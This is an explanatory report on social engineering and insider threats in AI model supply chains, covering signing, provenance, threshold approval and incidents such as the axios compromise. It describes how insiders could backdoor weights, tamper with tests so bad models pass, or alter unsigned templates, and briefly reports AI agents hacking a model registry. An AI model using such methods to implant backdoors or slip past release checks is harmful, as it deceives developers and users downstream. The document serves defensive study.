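# Social Engineering and Insider Threats in AI Model Supply Chains

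## How AI models are built, approved and signed

An AI model is a set of files. The largest files hold its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Smaller ones hold configuration settings, a tokenizer that splits text into units, and often a chat template that formats a conversation before the model processes it. The *model supply chain* is everything a model passes through before use: training data, training code, the software packages that the code depends on, the weights, the registry people download them from, and the applications that load them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in seven other countries also count hardware and third-party services.

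People hold the passwords, signing keys and upload tokens that protect this chain, and they approve each release. *Social engineering* means deceiving or pressuring one of them into giving access or approval. *Phishing* is social engineering that uses fake messages, sites or calls. An *insider* is an employee, contractor or supplier who misuses access that an organisation legitimately gave them.

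Attackers may want to steal a model or to change it. Copying unreleased weights breaks their secrecy but leaves the model that customers use unchanged. If an attacker alters the weights, the code or the template, the model loses its integrity and everyone downstream runs something the developer never intended. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) distinguishes the question of who can read the file from the question of whether it is the file the operator approved. One stolen credential can allow both attacks, since a write token on the public registry Hugging Face also grants read access, according to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*. The attacks still require different defences, because signing a model does not stop a thief from copying it. Once a developer has published the weights, they are no longer secret, and alteration becomes the main danger.

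### From training data to download

Google's announcement of a model-signing library, built with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, describes three stages of work: training a large foundation model, fine-tuning it for a task, and building the result into an application. Different teams usually handle these stages, sometimes at different companies. They hand the model over through a *model registry*, a site or internal store such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC catalogue.

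To build a model, engineers first collect text, clean it and keep it in cloud storage. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that anyone whose storage account has write access can alter that data. Training draws on each source in a set proportion, for instance 80 per cent from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. An engineer who edits these proportions changes what the model learns without altering any documents.

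Training code comes next. The credential here is a code-hosting account with permission to commit changes. CoSAI warns that a change to the source code could give the model's architecture a backdoor that only particular inputs trigger. The code also imports open-source packages maintained by people the company has never met. Each maintainer can upload a new version with a *publishing token*, a secret string that lets its holder publish under the maintainer's account. A single compromised Python package could silently modify training data. Attackers have deceived maintainers to gain access to open-source packages, as in the compromise of the JavaScript library axios.

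During training, the program saves intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to storage, and a later stage retrieves them. CoSAI calls storage a common route for insider threats because, with loose permissions or weak signing, a malicious insider could change the weights and affect many applications before anyone detected it. According to Google, such a change might slightly adjust the weights, add a hidden behaviour, or insert code that runs when a user loads the file.

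The company then evaluates the model. Anyone who can edit the test code or test data can let a bad model pass, again without touching the weights. After the tests, the release needs the consent of an *approver*, who can be a person or an automated account. The approver usually logs in and confirms a step in the *release pipeline*, the automated process that builds, signs and publishes the model. Approvers can read code changes line by line, but nobody can do the same with weights, which Google calls "an uninspectable collection". Approvers therefore rely on test results and colleagues' reports, both of which someone earlier in the process can manipulate.

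Two rules limit what one person can do in this process. *Multi-party approval* requires at least k of n authorised people to consent before an action takes effect. When k = 2, this is called two-person approval. *Least privilege* gives each person, program and token only the access needed for its task, and only for as long as necessary. Hugging Face (2026) applies least privilege to service accounts, which automated workflows use in place of a person's account. Administrators can give these accounts only fine-grained tokens, each limited to named resources.

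The pipeline now signs the model and uploads it with a publishing token. Paying organisations on Hugging Face can require an administrator to approve a member's fine-grained token before it works on their repositories. Administrators' own tokens don't need this approval, so an attacker who takes over one administrator's account can create a working token without anyone else approving it.

From here on, the registry's own staff and systems could replace the file. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked the platform earlier in the year. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) describes similar trouble at RubyGems.org, the older registry for the Ruby language. Attackers broke into it in 2013, and a server bug found in 2016 could have let someone replace certain packages. By Kalu and Davis's count, a user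 has to trust two parties in a direct transfer, three when a registry is involved, and four when the file also passes through a mirror or company cache. They argue for signing even when the registry is secure, because a signature travels with the file to a mirror and the registry's login rules and audit records do not.

### How a publisher signs a model

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key, or *signing key*, computes a signature over some data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. In June 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) common format for signing models.

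1. The signing program computes a cryptographic hash of every file. A hash is a short fingerprint, 256 bits long with the common SHA-256 method, and changing any part of the file changes it.
2. The program writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash, and puts it into a standard form.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It wraps the manifest, the signature and the material needed for checking (a public key or certificate, for example) into one separate signature file, which the publisher uploads beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
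5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest and whether the signer is someone the user trusts. It then hashes the downloaded files itself and compares the results with the list.

Let the publisher's files be f₁, …, fₙ at paths p₁, …, pₙ, and let H be the hash function. The manifest is M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))} and the signature is s = Sign(private key, M). A user who receives files g₁, …, gₙ accepts them only if Verify(public key, M, s) succeeds and H(gᵢ) = H(fᵢ) for every i. With SHA-256 as H, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so signing this short list protects many gigabytes of weights.

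Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) signs a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model and verifies it successfully, then deletes one configuration file, after which verification fails. It also explains that the format uses one manifest because, if each file had its own signature, someone could combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together.

The manifest protects only what the publisher puts in it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which developers sign the weights but not the templates or configuration files. An attacker can then change those files to alter the model's behaviour, and the signature still verifies. Signing the whole bundle, and checking all of it when the model runs, prevents that attack.

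CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so a change made during any of those steps would go out under NVIDIA's genuine signature. CoSAI proposes signing both at the end of training and at publication, so that a comparison shows whether anything changed in between. Neither signature would reveal tampering that happened before training ended. Google attaches the same condition to its own library, saying that users can rely on the model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

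A signature also does nothing until somebody checks it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, want checks when a model reaches a registry, when a team selects it for an application, and when it serves as input to another model. In practice verification on download is still a manual step, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. (How many models carry a signature at all is a matter for measurement.)

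### Stored keys and keyless signing

The OpenSSF format does not specify where the signing key comes from. NVIDIA uses a stored private key, and users check its signatures with the company's public certificate. A *code-signing certificate* is a document from a trusted authority that ties a signing key to a named publisher. The weakness of this older method is that the key persists, so anyone who copies it can sign malicious files on their own machine for as long as users trust the key. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of what an attacker can do with a leaked key.

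*Keyless signing* uses a private key that exists only for moments, so the signer has no key to store. Suppose Alice is releasing a model and signs it with Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a public signing service. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the process. Alice logs in with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token that confirms who she is. Her signing program generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate that binds the key to Alice's identity. The program then signs the model's manifest and uploads the signature and certificate to a public record called Rekor. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the private key is never written to disk, so nobody can find it there later. An automated pipeline can follow the same steps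 under its own identity.

Attackers can still steal a signer's login. Sigstore acknowledges that an attacker who controls an account can sign anything that users trust the account to sign. It recommends a second login factor for every signer, but the login protocol gives it no way to check whether an account has one. Social engineering therefore remains a threat, though an attacker may now need only a convincing fake login page instead of a signing key from a protected server.

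Keyless signing also requires trust in Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, because someone who took it over could issue certificates in anyone's name. Sigstore protects its own root keys by multi-party approval. The scheme allows for five root keys, kept offline. Adding new top-level keys requires three signatures, whereas signing a model in a developer's name requires only that developer's login.

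Rekor is a *transparency log*, a public record of signatures that anyone can add to and nobody can quietly remove an entry from. Users' software should reject a keyless signature that is missing from the log. An attacker who signs as Alice must therefore leave public evidence, which Alice can find. Someone who steals a stored key can sign without leaving that evidence. The log exposes a false signature only after it is made, and Sigstore says that detection depends on monitoring, so somebody has to watch the log for Alice's name. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that the log records who signed a file but not which registry distributed it.

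Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the signing log as a way to ensure that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them. This works if the insider signs a model outside the normal process and a colleague notices the entry. But if the insider changes the model before the regular signing job runs, the log won't reveal it, because the expected identity still signs at the expected time.

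### Provenance attestations and trusted publishing

Catching that kind of insider requires information about how the model was made. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of which source and which pipeline produced a file. In CoSAI's general form, identity A attests that process P produced model X from inputs I. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record under SLSA, a widely used framework for such statements, covers the build system, its instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the dependencies. CoSAI also proposes that publishers attest to a model's properties, such as its score on a given test. All of these attestations are still claims, and CoSAI expects users to decide whose claims they believe and to withdraw trust from anyone found to have made a false one.

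In its *Security model and considerations* for attestations, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software, gives an example of how a user might apply this. If every release of a package has come from one repository, and a new release comes from a different repository or has no attestation, the user's software can flag the difference. This method catches an attacker who builds the package elsewhere, but not one who gets a malicious change into the proper repository and lets the proper pipeline build it.

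*Trusted publishing* lets a project upload releases without a long-lived token that could be stolen from a laptop or settings page. The project's owner registers a specific pipeline with the registry. At release time, the pipeline presents a token from its identity provider and receives an upload token from the registry, which at PyPI expires after 15 minutes. Hugging Face introduced the same arrangement for models on 8 June 2026 (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

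The people who can change or start the pipeline then control releases. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, warns in guidance for package registries that trusted publishers "are not a panacea". PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing states that, by default, anyone with unrestricted commit access to the repository can also rewrite the publishing workflow. It recommends that named reviewers approve each run, and that the publishing job be kept separate from the build job so that less code can reach the token.

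### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key, or someone logged in under a certain identity, signed these exact bytes. According to Sigstore, it does not prove that the person logged in was the account's rightful owner, that this person should have signed the file, or that the file is any good. The signer may have been deceived about what the file contained, or may have meant harm from the start. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models found among 3.27 million public repositories. Whoever uploaded them could have signed them with their own key, and the signatures would have verified.

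The signature covers only the model's files. It does not cover the frameworks and hardware drivers that load the model, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes.

The developer's signature often does not cover the file that people run. Many users download a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Usually a third party makes this copy and publishes it with their own account and key. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of quantized copies in GGUF, a common format. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and compare the results bit for bit. Over 96 per cent of packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, can be checked this way. The problem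 is more that records are missing than that exact copies are impossible to reproduce, since GGUF has no field for the build environment. When Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the publishers had left out, they regenerated seven of eight files from four repositories exactly. Until publishers record such details, users have to trust that whoever converted the model did not add a backdoor, because the signature on a backdoored copy would still verify.

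### Three routes of attack

An attacker can get a malicious model or package released under a trusted name in three ways, and the controls described so far protect against some of these much better than others.

An attacker can take a credential by phishing a password, copying a signing key or stealing a publishing token, and then act as its owner. Keyless signing and trusted publishing are most useful against this kind of attack, because they leave fewer credentials to steal and make the remaining ones expire sooner. The transparency log also helps, because the owner can recognise a signature they didn't make.

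**Obtaining an approval.** The attacker persuades someone with the necessary authority to merge a code change, admit a new maintainer or release a version. The attacker steals no credential, so every login is genuine, short-lived tokens make no difference, and the log contains only actions that the account owners remember taking. Defense depends on whether the approver can tell a bad change from a good one, and whether a second approver would judge independently or believe the attacker's story too.

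**Using existing access.** An insider can change what their own account can reach without deceiving anyone. Least privilege limits that reach, and multi-party approval can force the insider to find an accomplice or fool a colleague. An insider's access can also outlast their job. PyPI attaches trusted publishers to projects, not people, so any pipeline a departing maintainer registered stays in place after they are removed and can keep publishing until someone notices and removes it.

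## Formal models: what several keys or approvers can guarantee

Every security design assumes a threat model, which defines what attackers can do and who is trusted. Published designs for protecting AI models usually treat the people who sign and approve the models as trusted, so they don't account for a signer who is deceived or disloyal.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built *Sentry*, a system that checks a model's signature while the model loads into a graphics processor, because ordinary checking is slow. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a main processor. Sentry authenticated models up to 269 times faster, so a company could check a model every time it loads one. Gan and Ghodsi want such frequent checks partly because of insiders, and cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Their threat model covers tampering in transit,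 at the registry and on the user's disk, but they assume that the signers, the verifiers and the key infrastructure are secure. Sentry would therefore detect an intern's changes to stored weights after a colleague has signed them, but not earlier changes to the training code, because the colleague would unknowingly sign a sabotaged model and the signature would verify.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) tracks a model through its whole production. At each step, a program hashes everything that goes in and comes out. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. A key generated there signs a record of the step, and each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the model back to its data. In tests, this slowed training by less than 8 per cent.

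Atlas covers more insiders than Sentry. Its threat model includes malicious staff at the registry and at the cloud company that runs the training, and producers who misstate what went into a model. But it trusts the verifiers, the model's users and the operators of the log that holds the known good hashes, and it assumes that their organisations manage keys and access well. If an engineer persuades the log's operator to record a backdoored model's hash as the good one, every later check compares the model with that hash and passes. Similarly, if reviewers accept a training script with a hidden flaw, the hardware accurately records that the approved script ran.

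Both designs therefore depend on a few people being honest and hard to fool. Multi-party approval is meant to avoid relying on any one of them.

### Thresholds and separate roles

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, asked what an update system can still guarantee once an attacker holds some of its keys. They treat an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to one who has stolen the key, which makes their results relevant to social engineering. They had in mind a 2008 case in which an intruder at Red Hat signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, although Red Hat believed its hardware had kept the key itself safe.

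Their design, The Update Framework (TUF), requires a threshold number of signatures. A user's program has a list of n authorised keys and accepts a file only with valid signatures from at least k of them, so an attacker with k − 1 keys cannot get a file accepted. This needs no special cryptography, because the program can count ordinary signatures. TUF also divides authority among four roles, so that misuse of the keys a project uses most often does the least damage.

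| Role | What it signs | Keys recommended | What an attacker gains from this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for all roles | A threshold, used rarely and protected best | Full control |
| Targets | The names and hashes of files that users may install | A threshold, at least 2 of 2 | Nothing immediately |
| Release | A list of which metadata files belong together | Usually one | Nothing immediately |
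| Timestamp | A short-lived pointer to the newest release list | One, on an automated system | The power to hide new updates for a time |

To make users install a malicious file, an attacker without the root keys must control the targets, release and timestamp roles. Many projects sign timestamps automatically, and some sign release lists that way too. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that what users install may then depend almost entirely on the targets role. A company that distributed models through TUF would therefore get most of its protection from the number of signatures required on the list of approved weights.

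TUF supports least privilege through delegation. In a prototype for PyPI, which then held more than 8,000 libraries, each library had its own role, so a developer's stolen key could not authorise a change to anyone else's library.

If keys are compromised, the root keyholders sign a new list without them. Fedora, a Linux distribution, had no such mechanism when an intruder reached its signing server in August 2008. Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have held. TUF has the same problem if an attacker obtains enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, because the project then needs some other trusted channel to reach its users.

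Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes for managing its code are secure. If a malicious change has already entered the code, all k signers can follow the rules and still authorise a bad release.

### Thresholds for source code

gittuf applies thresholds earlier, in the repository where developers keep their source code. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, designed it for Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code. Sites such as GitHub host Git repositories and enforce review rules, but a single administrator can switch off a rule, push a change and switch the rule back on. With gittuf, the rules are files inside the repository, and changing them takes signatures from a threshold of its owners.

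In one example, a change to the main branch needs signatures from two of three developers, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice signs an approval that specifies the branch, its current state and the hash of all its files after the change. Bob then makes the change and signs a log entry recording it. Every other developer's copy of gittuf checks that two different people signed and that the resulting files match the hash Alice approved. Bob therefore cannot add a line after her review, and nobody can reuse her approval later to return the branch to an older state.

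Git lets developers sign each change but not the pointer that marks the newest one. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that a hostile server can move that pointer back to an earlier version, whose signature will still verify. gittuf therefore records each move of the pointer in a log, a chain of signed entries that all developers hold. One honest developer with permission to push is enough to detect a breach of the rules and restore the last valid version.

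gittuf adds little overhead. In the repositories of Git and Kubernetes, a large infrastructure project, it increased storage by less than 4 per cent and took at most 0.59 seconds on average to verify each push. Bloomberg was testing it when the paper appeared, and OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* reports that the foundation promoted it to the next stage of maturity.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues compared gittuf's design with seven past attacks and concluded that it would have protected against all of them. This analysis on paper favours gittuf because the attackers broke into servers, exploited bugs or took over accounts, and none persuaded the required number of reviewers to accept a change. If an attacker did, gittuf would record the change as properly authorised. It would also treat weaker rules as authorised if a threshold of owners conspired to adopt them, although everyone could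 see the new rules and the project could recover if the root keys remained safe.

An implementation can also fail when the design is sound. Mondoo, a security company, lists a flaw that let anyone with push access to gittuf's log restore an older set of rules. The threshold check passed because enough owners had signed those rules in the past, but it did not establish that they still agreed to them.

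Reviewers cannot read model weights the way they read code, so two people who sign the same file may both be relying on one test report.

### How much a second or third approver helps

A simple calculation shows what thresholds achieve when approvers fail separately. Suppose an attacker has probability p of compromising each of n approvers, and that success with one makes success with another no more likely. The chance of obtaining at least k approvals is

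P(k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n. Now add a probability q of one shared failure that yields every approval at once, such as a stolen administrator account. The total becomes q + (1 − q)P(k). With five approvers, p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the results are:

| Approvals needed (k) | Separate failures only | With a 1% shared failure |
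|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% |

These inputs are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the figures. Nobody has measured p or q for a model release, and Samuel and colleagues write that the risk to keys "cannot be clearly quantified". Requiring two approvals instead of one, as official dual-authorisation rules do, cuts the risk about tenfold if approvers fail separately and about sevenfold if there is also a shared failure. A third approval cuts the remaining risk nearly twentyfold in the first case but only threefold in the second, where even requiring all five leaves the attacker a 1 per cent chance. Beyond three approvals, making approvers more independent reduces the risk more than requiring further approvals, since halving the shared failure to 0.5 per cent with k = 3 brings the total down to 0.6 per cent.

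Adding approvers can increase the risk. If a company doubles its pool to ten approvers but still requires three, the attacker has more people to try. If approvers fail independently, the attacker's chance of getting three approvals rises about tenfold, to 1.15 per cent.

Several keys can be compromised together in many ways. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store them together, which makes them as weak as a single key. They recommend using separate machines, different passwords, and different key types and software libraries. Sigstore chose its five root keyholders from different companies and universities, so a manager at one employer cannot order three of them to sign.

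Deception can cause a shared failure even when the two keys are on separate machines. If an attacker's story convinces one approver in five, it will convince two approvers who judge it independently 4 per cent of the time. If the second approver sees that a colleague has agreed and then believes the story half the time, the figure rises to 10 per cent.

An automated pipeline can also undo the separation if five developers review the code but one machine builds and signs the result. Requiring several people to approve code changes does not protect against an attacker who enters after the last approval. In May 2026, according to SLSA (2026), attackers took a genuine identity token from the memory of a build machine and used it to sign malicious packages through Sigstore. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. The attestations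 were cryptographically valid, although the build platform lacked the isolation that SLSA requires at the level the packages appeared to meet.

### Public logs and the rogue insider

Sigstore's technical documents do not fully support its claim that public logging keeps a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. In them, Sigstore says that its certificate authority does not monitor the log of the certificates it issues and that users must do so. An insider with a valid login can therefore sign a model, and the log will accept the entry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) likewise states that a log's strength comes from monitoring and that it does not keep malicious entries out.

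Users' software can also stop the insider by restricting whose signatures it accepts. Sigstore tells users to set a policy on which identities may sign which files. If the policy accepts only the company's release pipeline, a model signed with an employee's personal login fails verification. The insider must then get the model through the pipeline, where approval rules apply. If the policy accepts any address at the company, the signature verifies and only a watcher can catch it.

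Monitoring the logs has been difficult in practice. In December 2025 Trail of Bits was still preparing Sigstore's monitoring tool for production use, and a service that would send alerts without any setup was only a proposal. Browsers have relied for years on similar public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Yet in September 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that a certificate authority called Fina had issued certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up internet names. The first dated from February 2024, some eighteen months earlier, and Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders.

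Cloudflare runs such logs and sells alerts based on them. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, it admitted, "We failed three times." Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and its filtering could not have separated the rogue certificates from the many legitimate ones. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, describe the same "noise problem" among customers, whose alerts filled with Cloudflare's own routine renewals.

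A company that releases a few models a month can more easily spot unplanned signatures, because someone can compare each log entry with the release calendar. This works even when a signature carries the pipeline's genuine identity, as those on the forged releases of May 2026 did. The alerts should go to a person who cannot publish models, because an insider who receives them can ignore them.

### Delay, lost keys and ways around them

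Thresholds make it harder for both attackers and the company to release a model. Yelgundhalli and colleagues let projects choose k because waiting for every privileged user can cause significant delays. By the same formula, if each of five keyholders is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, through illness or a lost key, a rule requiring all five keys would block 22.6 per cent of releases. Requiring four keys would block 2.3 per cent, and requiring three would block 0.12 per cent. Samuel and colleagues suggest a minimum of two keys out of two for small projects. That rule would block almost 10 per cent of releases, and permanently losing either key would halt releases until the root keyholders replaced it.

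The obvious remedy, an emergency role, can undo the protection of a threshold. Suppose a company requires three of five approvals but keeps one account that can publish alone in a crisis. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking that account, the total risk rises from 0.12 to 5.1 per cent. A Hugging Face administrator whose token can publish without approval creates the same weakness. It is safer to let one person stop or reverse a release but require several to make one. gittuf's recovery procedure works roughly this way, since a single authorised developer can restore the last valid version but cannot add new code to a protected branch alone. A disloyal employee could abuse the power to stop releases to cause delay, but not to distribute a backdoor.

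A waiting period between approval and publication gives a watcher time to object, so a bad release can be stopped before it is published. If an independent watcher caught nine in ten bad releases during the wait, the 3.2 per cent risk under two approvals would drop to about 0.3 per cent. To be independent, the watcher must not rely on the same administrator account or test report as the approvers. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes, but a company that exempts them gives attackers a reason to call their change urgent.

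Key rotation helps against attackers who collect keys slowly. If each key has a 5 per cent chance of theft per year and nobody replaces any, an attacker has a 2.3 per cent chance of holding three of five keys after three years. Replacing all the keys every year, assuming this shuts out whoever copied the old ones, reduces the chance to about 0.35 per cent over the same period. TUF forces some renewal by giving every signed list an expiry date, but Samuel and colleagues allow the root list to last for years because each use of the root keys exposes them to theft. Under gittuf, signatures made before a key's replacement stay valid, so a project can remove a departing developer without invalidating their past work. Rotation helps much less against a disloyal or easily deceived keyholder who stays in the job, because the same person receives the new key.

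## Incident reports: developers deceived into giving up publishing and signing credentials

Incident reports describe, sometimes minute by minute, how attackers obtained a publisher's credentials and which controls failed to stop them. They can't supply the missing figure for how often attempts to deceive keyholders succeed.

The fullest account comes from Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for sending and fetching data over the web. The library is unrelated to the American news outlet Axios, which reported on the attack's consequences.

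### The axios compromise of March 2026

Developers install axios from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, reports that axios has over 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Anyone who can publish a version of axios can run code on many machines, including some that build software for AI companies.

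Saayman posted his account on 2 April, and Solar Designer (2026), a pseudonymous security developer, copied much of it to a public mailing list. About two weeks before 31 March, someone posing as a company's founder had contacted Saayman. The company was real and well known, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the impostors had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with a plausible name, channels full of LinkedIn posts, and member profiles for the company's team and for other open-source maintainers. Saayman presumes that the team's profiles were fake.

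Saayman then joined a Microsoft Teams video call with what looked like a group of people. During the call, he learned that something on his computer was supposedly out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the machine. In his account, nobody asked him for a password, a token or access to axios, so training to refuse such requests would not have helped.

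The trojan gave the attackers his npm credentials. What they did next took less than a day.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attackers publish plain-crypto-js, a package named to resemble the genuine crypto-js |
| 31 March, 00:21 | They publish axios 1.14.1, which installs plain-crypto-js |
| About 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4 with the same addition; outsiders notice and file reports, which the attackers delete from Saayman's account |
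| 01:38 | A second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, proposes marking the bad versions as deprecated, warns users about the deleted reports and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both versions of axios |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

In version 1.14.1, the attackers added one dependency that axios never used and did not change axios's own code. npm runs a package's install script automatically, so installing axios also ran the attackers' script, which downloaded a trojan for the developer's operating system.

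Bugs in the malware limited the damage. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux trojan sent the attackers a listing of the user's folders and then crashed on the kind of automated machine that runs most builds. The Windows version set itself to restart at each login but never opened a session with the attackers. The attackers could have fixed both bugs, so the axios users who escaped harm because of them were lucky.

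Saayman's account had two-factor login enabled. At first he could not explain how the attackers had got in, and he guessed that they had used a recovery code. The trojan is a simpler explanation, because a second factor protects the login, and an attacker who controls the owner's computer may be able to use a session that is already logged in.

Saayman had set up trusted publishing for the 1.x versions of axios, while the older 0.x line still relied on a long-lived publishing token. The attackers published releases in both lines directly from the account, because npm still accepted manual uploads to the 1.x line even with trusted publishing set up.

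npm's public record for axios 1.14.0 listed GitHub Actions, the service that runs axios's release pipeline, as the publisher. The record for 1.14.1 listed Saayman's account, which now had an unfamiliar email address. Software that compared each release with the previous one could have rejected 1.14.1 immediately. PyPI suggests a similar check for Python packages.

The project's permissions made the attack harder to stop. A single account could make a release, and DigitalBrainJS, the maintainer trying to stop it, had fewer rights than the stolen account. DigitalBrainJS couldn't revoke that account's access or keep the attackers from undoing repairs, and had to ask npm for help.

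### From axios to OpenAI's signing certificate

While the compromised version was available, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job was part of the process for signing its macOS apps. The job had access to a code-signing certificate and to the material for notarization, a check that Apple performs on Mac software. The certificate covered the ChatGPT desktop app, the coding tools Codex and Codex CLI, and the Atlas browser. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, warns that hackers with the certificate could make phony OpenAI apps look legitimate.

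The attackers got their code into a job that handled OpenAI's signing material by deceiving one volunteer, without having to deceive anyone at the company.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely" not taken the certificate. It based this on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps, and other factors it did not list. It found no sign that anyone had altered its software or accessed user data. It still treated the certificate as compromised, hired an outside forensics firm, and issued new versions of its Mac apps under a new certificate.

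The company named two configuration errors. First, the job referred to a component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the hash of one exact version. Second, the configuration set no minimum release age, which makes a package manager ignore versions newer than a chosen age. The malicious versions of axios were available for just under three hours, so a one-day minimum would have kept them out.

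A third weakness, which OpenAI does not list as an error, is that the job that downloaded outside code also had access to the certificate. This goes against the principle of least privilege and PyPI's advice to separate building from publishing. If OpenAI is right about the timing, the order of the steps protected the certificate. OpenAI does not say whether it chose that order as a safeguard.

OpenAI announced the incident on 10 April and scheduled the certificate's revocation for 8 May. Immediate revocation could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with the old certificate. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarizing anything signed with it. A forged app would then lack notarization, and macOS would block it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

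Notarization also helped the investigation because Apple does it centrally, so OpenAI could check that it recognised everything notarized under the old certificate. Central notarization serves some of the same purpose for Mac apps as a transparency log does for keyless signatures. The check would have missed a forged app that the thief never submitted to Apple, but getting people to run such an app would have been much harder.

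### Chalk and debug, September 2025

Six months before the axios attack, a much simpler deception had worked on another npm maintainer. Josh Junon maintained chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. On 8 September 2025 he received an email that seemed to come from npm and asked him to renew his two-factor login. The link led to a copy of npm's website, where Junon entered his username, password and a current one-time code. The attackers used these to take over his account. He said publicly that he had followed the link on his phone, when normally he would have gone to the site directly.

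The attackers then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code was designed to redirect cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser. The malicious versions stayed available for about two hours.

Junon also used two-factor login, but the attackers got past it because a one-time code works for whoever enters it first. A hardware security key would not have worked on the copied site, since it works only at the web address where its owner registered it. It would have helped Saayman much less, because his attackers already had access to his computer. Calling both cases "phishing" obscures this difference. A company that buys security keys for its release staff addresses the kind of attack used on Junon but remains exposed to much of the risk in Saayman's case.

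Later that month, a self-spreading attack called Shai-Hulud hit npm. GitHub, which owns the registry, responded with immediate advice for maintainers and a plan to harden publishing. The plan included moving maintainers from one-time codes to security keys and passkeys, and ending the use of long-lived publishing tokens. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the GitHub recommendations for npm maintainers* (2026) describes the advice as sound but brief. The axios attack came after the advice was published, when the project's 0.x line still had its publishing token.

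### Mastra, June 2026

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI agents. Its core package is downloaded about 4 million times a month. On 17 June 2026 (UTC), attackers used one maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of more than a hundred Mastra packages.

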